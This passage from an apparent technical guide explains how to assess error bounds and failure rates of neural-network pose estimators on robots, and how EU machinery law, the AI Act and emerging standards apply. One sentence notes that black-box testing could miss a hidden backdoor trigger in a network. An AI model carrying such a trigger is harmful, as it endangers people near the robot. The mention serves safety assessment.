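| Over which inputs? | All poses from 0.3 to 3 m, with stated limits on light and noise | Altered copies of 200 photographs |
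| By proof or by sampling? | A proof that lists its measured assumptions, or a miss rate with the number of test cases | The largest error on a test grid, presented as a limit for every pose |
| For which software version? | Named weights, image resizing routine, number format and computer | The network as it was before conversion for the robot's chip |
| How large is the bound against the clearance? | 2 mm sideways, where the task allows 3.3 mm | An average error, or a bound wider than the socket |
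| Who checks the conditions in use? | A monitor with a measured detection rate, and a daily lens check | Nobody, because the site is assumed to be normal |
| What happens when they fail? | The robot stops within a distance that engineers have tested | The robot continues on its last estimate |

Engineers can work around a bound that is slightly too large by widening the socket or driving the robot more slowly. But if the bound covers only altered copies of 200 photographs, no change to the robot helps, and the supplier needs a different method.

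Suppose a supplier offers a certificate that position error is at most 25 mm on 99% of images, calibrated on 2,000 photographs. That meets the docking robot's distance tolerance at 1 m, but it is more than seven times the 3.3 mm sideways tolerance. Before rejecting the offer, the assessor should ask for a separate figure for each axis and find out whether the photographs were taken of this panel, in this building, with this camera.

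Retraining the network on a few hundred new images can lower its average error and still invalidate its error bound, so each new version needs a new proof or calibration. Ladner and colleagues compute their pose sets without a network, so the sets need recomputing only when the camera, the target or the region of poses changes. The software that cleans the images still needs checking after every update.

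### Failure rates per hour

Machine safety engineers usually ask how often a safety function fails. ISO 13849, a widely used standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems, assigns these functions performance levels from a to e. Level d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that a Finnish testing company had certified its robot arm, which works near people without a fence, and that all the arm's safety functions meet level d.

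Showing such a rate by testing alone takes a very long time. If a robot fails at random λ times per hour on average, the chance of no failure in T hours is e^(−λT). For a robot at the level d limit of λ = 1/1,000,000, the chance of no failure in three million hours is e^(−3), or 5%. A failure-free test of that length therefore shows with 95% confidence that a robot's failure rate is below the limit. The test would take one robot 342 years of continuous operation, or a thousand robots 125 days. If one failure occurs during the test, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million hours, or 198 days for the thousand robots.

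Software updates make this harder. If the manufacturer changes the network every month, the thousand robots never complete 125 days on one version. The robots also have to encounter the full variety of conditions, because three million hours in one well-lit warehouse provide little evidence of how the network performs in a loading bay at dusk.

Engineers rarely test a conventional safety function this way. They calculate its failure rate from records of how often relays, valves and processors fail, then duplicate the critical parts and add self-tests. This works because parts wear out or break at fairly predictable rates. A neural network does not wear out, but it gives the same wrong output whenever it receives the same image. If a second camera feeds the same network, the estimates from both cameras will often be wrong at the same moment.

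### Why coverage per image is not a failure rate

At 30 frames per second, a robot processes 108,000 images an hour. The error exceeds a bound with 90% coverage on about 10,800 of them, and a bound with 99% coverage on about 1,080. These rates are far higher than one failure per million hours, but not every miss is a dangerous failure. The error may be only a millimetre over the bound, in the safe direction, or gone by the next frame.

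The danger depends on how the misses are spread over time, which coverage does not measure. Suppose the docking robot acts on the shortest of its last six distance estimates, so that only six overestimates in a row can mislead it. Suppose also that coverage is exactly 99% and every miss is a large overestimate. If the misses are independent, six in a row occur about once in nine million hours, which would meet level d. With the same coverage but misses in runs of 30, the robot is misled 36 times an hour.

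Making the miss rate itself small enough is impractical, because calibrating for less than one miss per million hours would take about 108 billion labelled images, or a million hours of video.

Calibrating on whole approaches removes the problem of runs, but the permitted miss rate is still far too high for some tasks. If the robot docks six times an hour and 99% of approaches stay within the bound, one approach goes outside it about every 17 hours. A conformal bound on its own is therefore reasonable evidence when a miss would only scratch a plug, but not when it could injure someone.

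### Dividing the claim into parts that tests can reach

With a worst-case proof, a dangerous perception failure needs two events. A condition has to break, and the monitor has to miss it. If these are independent,

dangerous failures per hour ≤ (condition breaks per hour) × (share of breaks the monitor misses)

Suppose the conditions break at most once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses at most one break in 100. Multiplying these rates gives at most one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, which is ten times the limit for level d. If the monitor misses at most one break in 1,000, the result is at most one dangerous failure per million hours, which is exactly the limit.

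Tests can support both figures. Running for 3,000 hours without a broken condition supports the first with 95% confidence, and ten robots running continuously can do that in about 13 days. The second is supported with the same confidence if the monitor catches all of 2,995 deliberately created faults. Each claim has a 5% chance of being accepted wrongly, so confidence in both together is at least 90%. Raising it to 95% takes about 3,700 hours and 3,700 faults.

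This is much less than three million hours, but the calculation depends on realistic tests. During the 3,000 hours, engineers need an independent reference, such as motion capture, to notice when a condition breaks. The artificial faults have to resemble real ones, and engineers can't predict every way a lens can get dirty. The robot also has to respond safely to every alarm. The division does not work for a conformal bound, because that bound is wrong on some images even when all its conditions hold.

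Standards for cars have moved in the same direction. Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026) explains that ISO 8800, the 2024 standard for AI in road vehicles, requires engineers to document the conditions in which an AI component is expected to work safely and to show that the vehicle enforces those limits while driving.

### What European law requires of machines

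The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers most industrial and warehouse robots. Aircraft and road vehicles largely fall under other laws, and machines built for temporary use in research laboratories are exempt.

The regulation sets no maximum pose error and no failure rate for a neural network. Several of its requirements do correspond to questions in the table:

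- Manufacturers have to consider foreseeable abnormal situations as well as the intended conditions of use.
- The machine has to identify the software it needs to operate safely, and to make that information available at all times.
- It has to be able to keep a log of the safety software versions uploaded to it, for five years after each upload.
- Autonomous machines with "self-evolving" behaviour must not act beyond their defined task and movement space. They must also be able to record data about safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year.

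Under the requirement about abnormal situations, the manufacturer has to deal with foreseeable conditions that a certificate leaves out. For example, if a proof assumes a clean lens, the manufacturer has to deal with mud on the lens by some other means.

Some machine-learning systems also need an outside assessment. The regulation lists safety components, and systems built into machines, that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), manufacturers must involve a notified body for these, which is an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

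Whether a pose estimator is on this list depends partly on its job. One that keeps the robot half a metre away from a person performs a safety function, but one that only guides the plug into the socket probably does not.

The other half of the test is less clear, because the regulation does not define "self-evolving". The testing company Intertek (2025) reads the term as including networks that stop learning before they go into use, which would cover nearly every keypoint network. Intertek sells assessments, so it benefits from a broad reading. But a manufacturer who relies on the narrow reading risks selling a machine without a legally required assessment.

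Industry has complained about this uncertainty. Four trade associations asked for a delay of at least 24 months to the AI provisions, then dropped the request in early 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. The Commission is writing a legally non-binding guide to the regulation. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the machinery expert group approved the first chapters in November 2026, but that the editors had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions.

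The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will affect robots only indirectly. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), removed machinery from the products to which the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The amending law also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

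Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the wait a "two-year limbo". That is fair for the AI Act's specific duties, such as those on training data quality, but less fair for safety as a whole, because the Machinery Regulation's requirements and the outside assessment apply from January 2027. In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act as evidence of compliance. IBF Solutions reports that the EU officially listed the first of these in October 2026. It covers the manufacturer's quality management, so it does not help an assessor decide whether a 5 cm error bound is acceptable.

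### What standards and assessors accept

No published international standard sets general requirements for using AI in a machine's safety functions. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), describes the risks and available methods but sets no requirements. The ISO/IEC 22440 series is meant to supply them. Its third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when a comment period on it closed in April 2026.

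DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's page on the first part, lists three uses that the requirements will cover: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system controlled by AI, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. A certified keypoint network that sets a robot's safe distance is AI inside a safety function. A laser that stops the robot regardless of the network's output is a conventional safety function.

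An October 2026 announcement by TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, suggests that an assessor will consider evidence from sampling. TÜV SÜD's partner QuantPi tests AI systems and reports their behaviour with statistical confidence limits. QuantPi's chief executive says that a notified body for machinery has formally recognised this evidence. The announcement is a company statement and gives no details of any approved robot, miss rate or confidence level, so a manufacturer should agree on the required figures with its own notified body before collecting any data.

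QuantPi tests a model without access to its weights. This lets suppliers keep their networks secret, but the tests can find only failures that occur on the test images. If the test computer rounds numbers differently from the robot's computer, the tests could also miss a hidden trigger like those Szász and colleagues built.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on AI in aviation on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) explains that these rules prepare for AI that assists people or works with them, and that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to each area of aviation. A runway pose estimator that advises a pilot would fit the first proposal's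 scope. One that lands an aircraft with no pilot involved would be closer to "advanced automation", which EASA has so far covered only in a proposed new issue of its guidance paper.

### Robots with no pose estimate to certify

Some robots now run a single model that takes camera images, often with a written instruction, and outputs movements directly. The model may represent the panel's position internally, but it does not output that position in metres. There is therefore no pose estimate to bound, and the methods in the earlier sections cannot certify the robot's decisions.

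Engineers can test the whole robot, but this gives only weak evidence of safety. If 299 approaches end without a collision, an engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of approaches would collide. At six approaches an hour, a collision rate just under 1% would still mean a collision about every 17 hours. According to TÜV SÜD's announcement, engineers can also hardly model or test every situation that humanoid and mobile robots will meet, because these robots work in changing surroundings among people.

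A more practical approach is to leave the model uncertified and limit what its commands can do. The speed filter for the docking robot works with any source of commands because it needs only the measured distance and the error bound ε. If the distance comes from a certified pose estimator, the certificate provides ε for the filter. If it comes from a laser with a 0.05 m error bound, the robot can keep its distance without a certified camera.

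This arrangement still needs a plan for when the filter refuses a command. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues that automation teams have to define approved exit states for a robot whose permission to act is withdrawn. For example, a robot holding a heavy part above a bench should probably lower it before switching off.

The sensors the filter needs depend on what the robot has to avoid. A fixed arm can stay inside its permitted space using only the angle sensors in its joints. To avoid people, it needs a sensor that detects them, whatever the pose of the part it is handling. A mobile robot that has to stay out of a marked zone must know its own position. If it gets that position from a camera, it needs a certified pose estimate even when a single model chooses all its movements.
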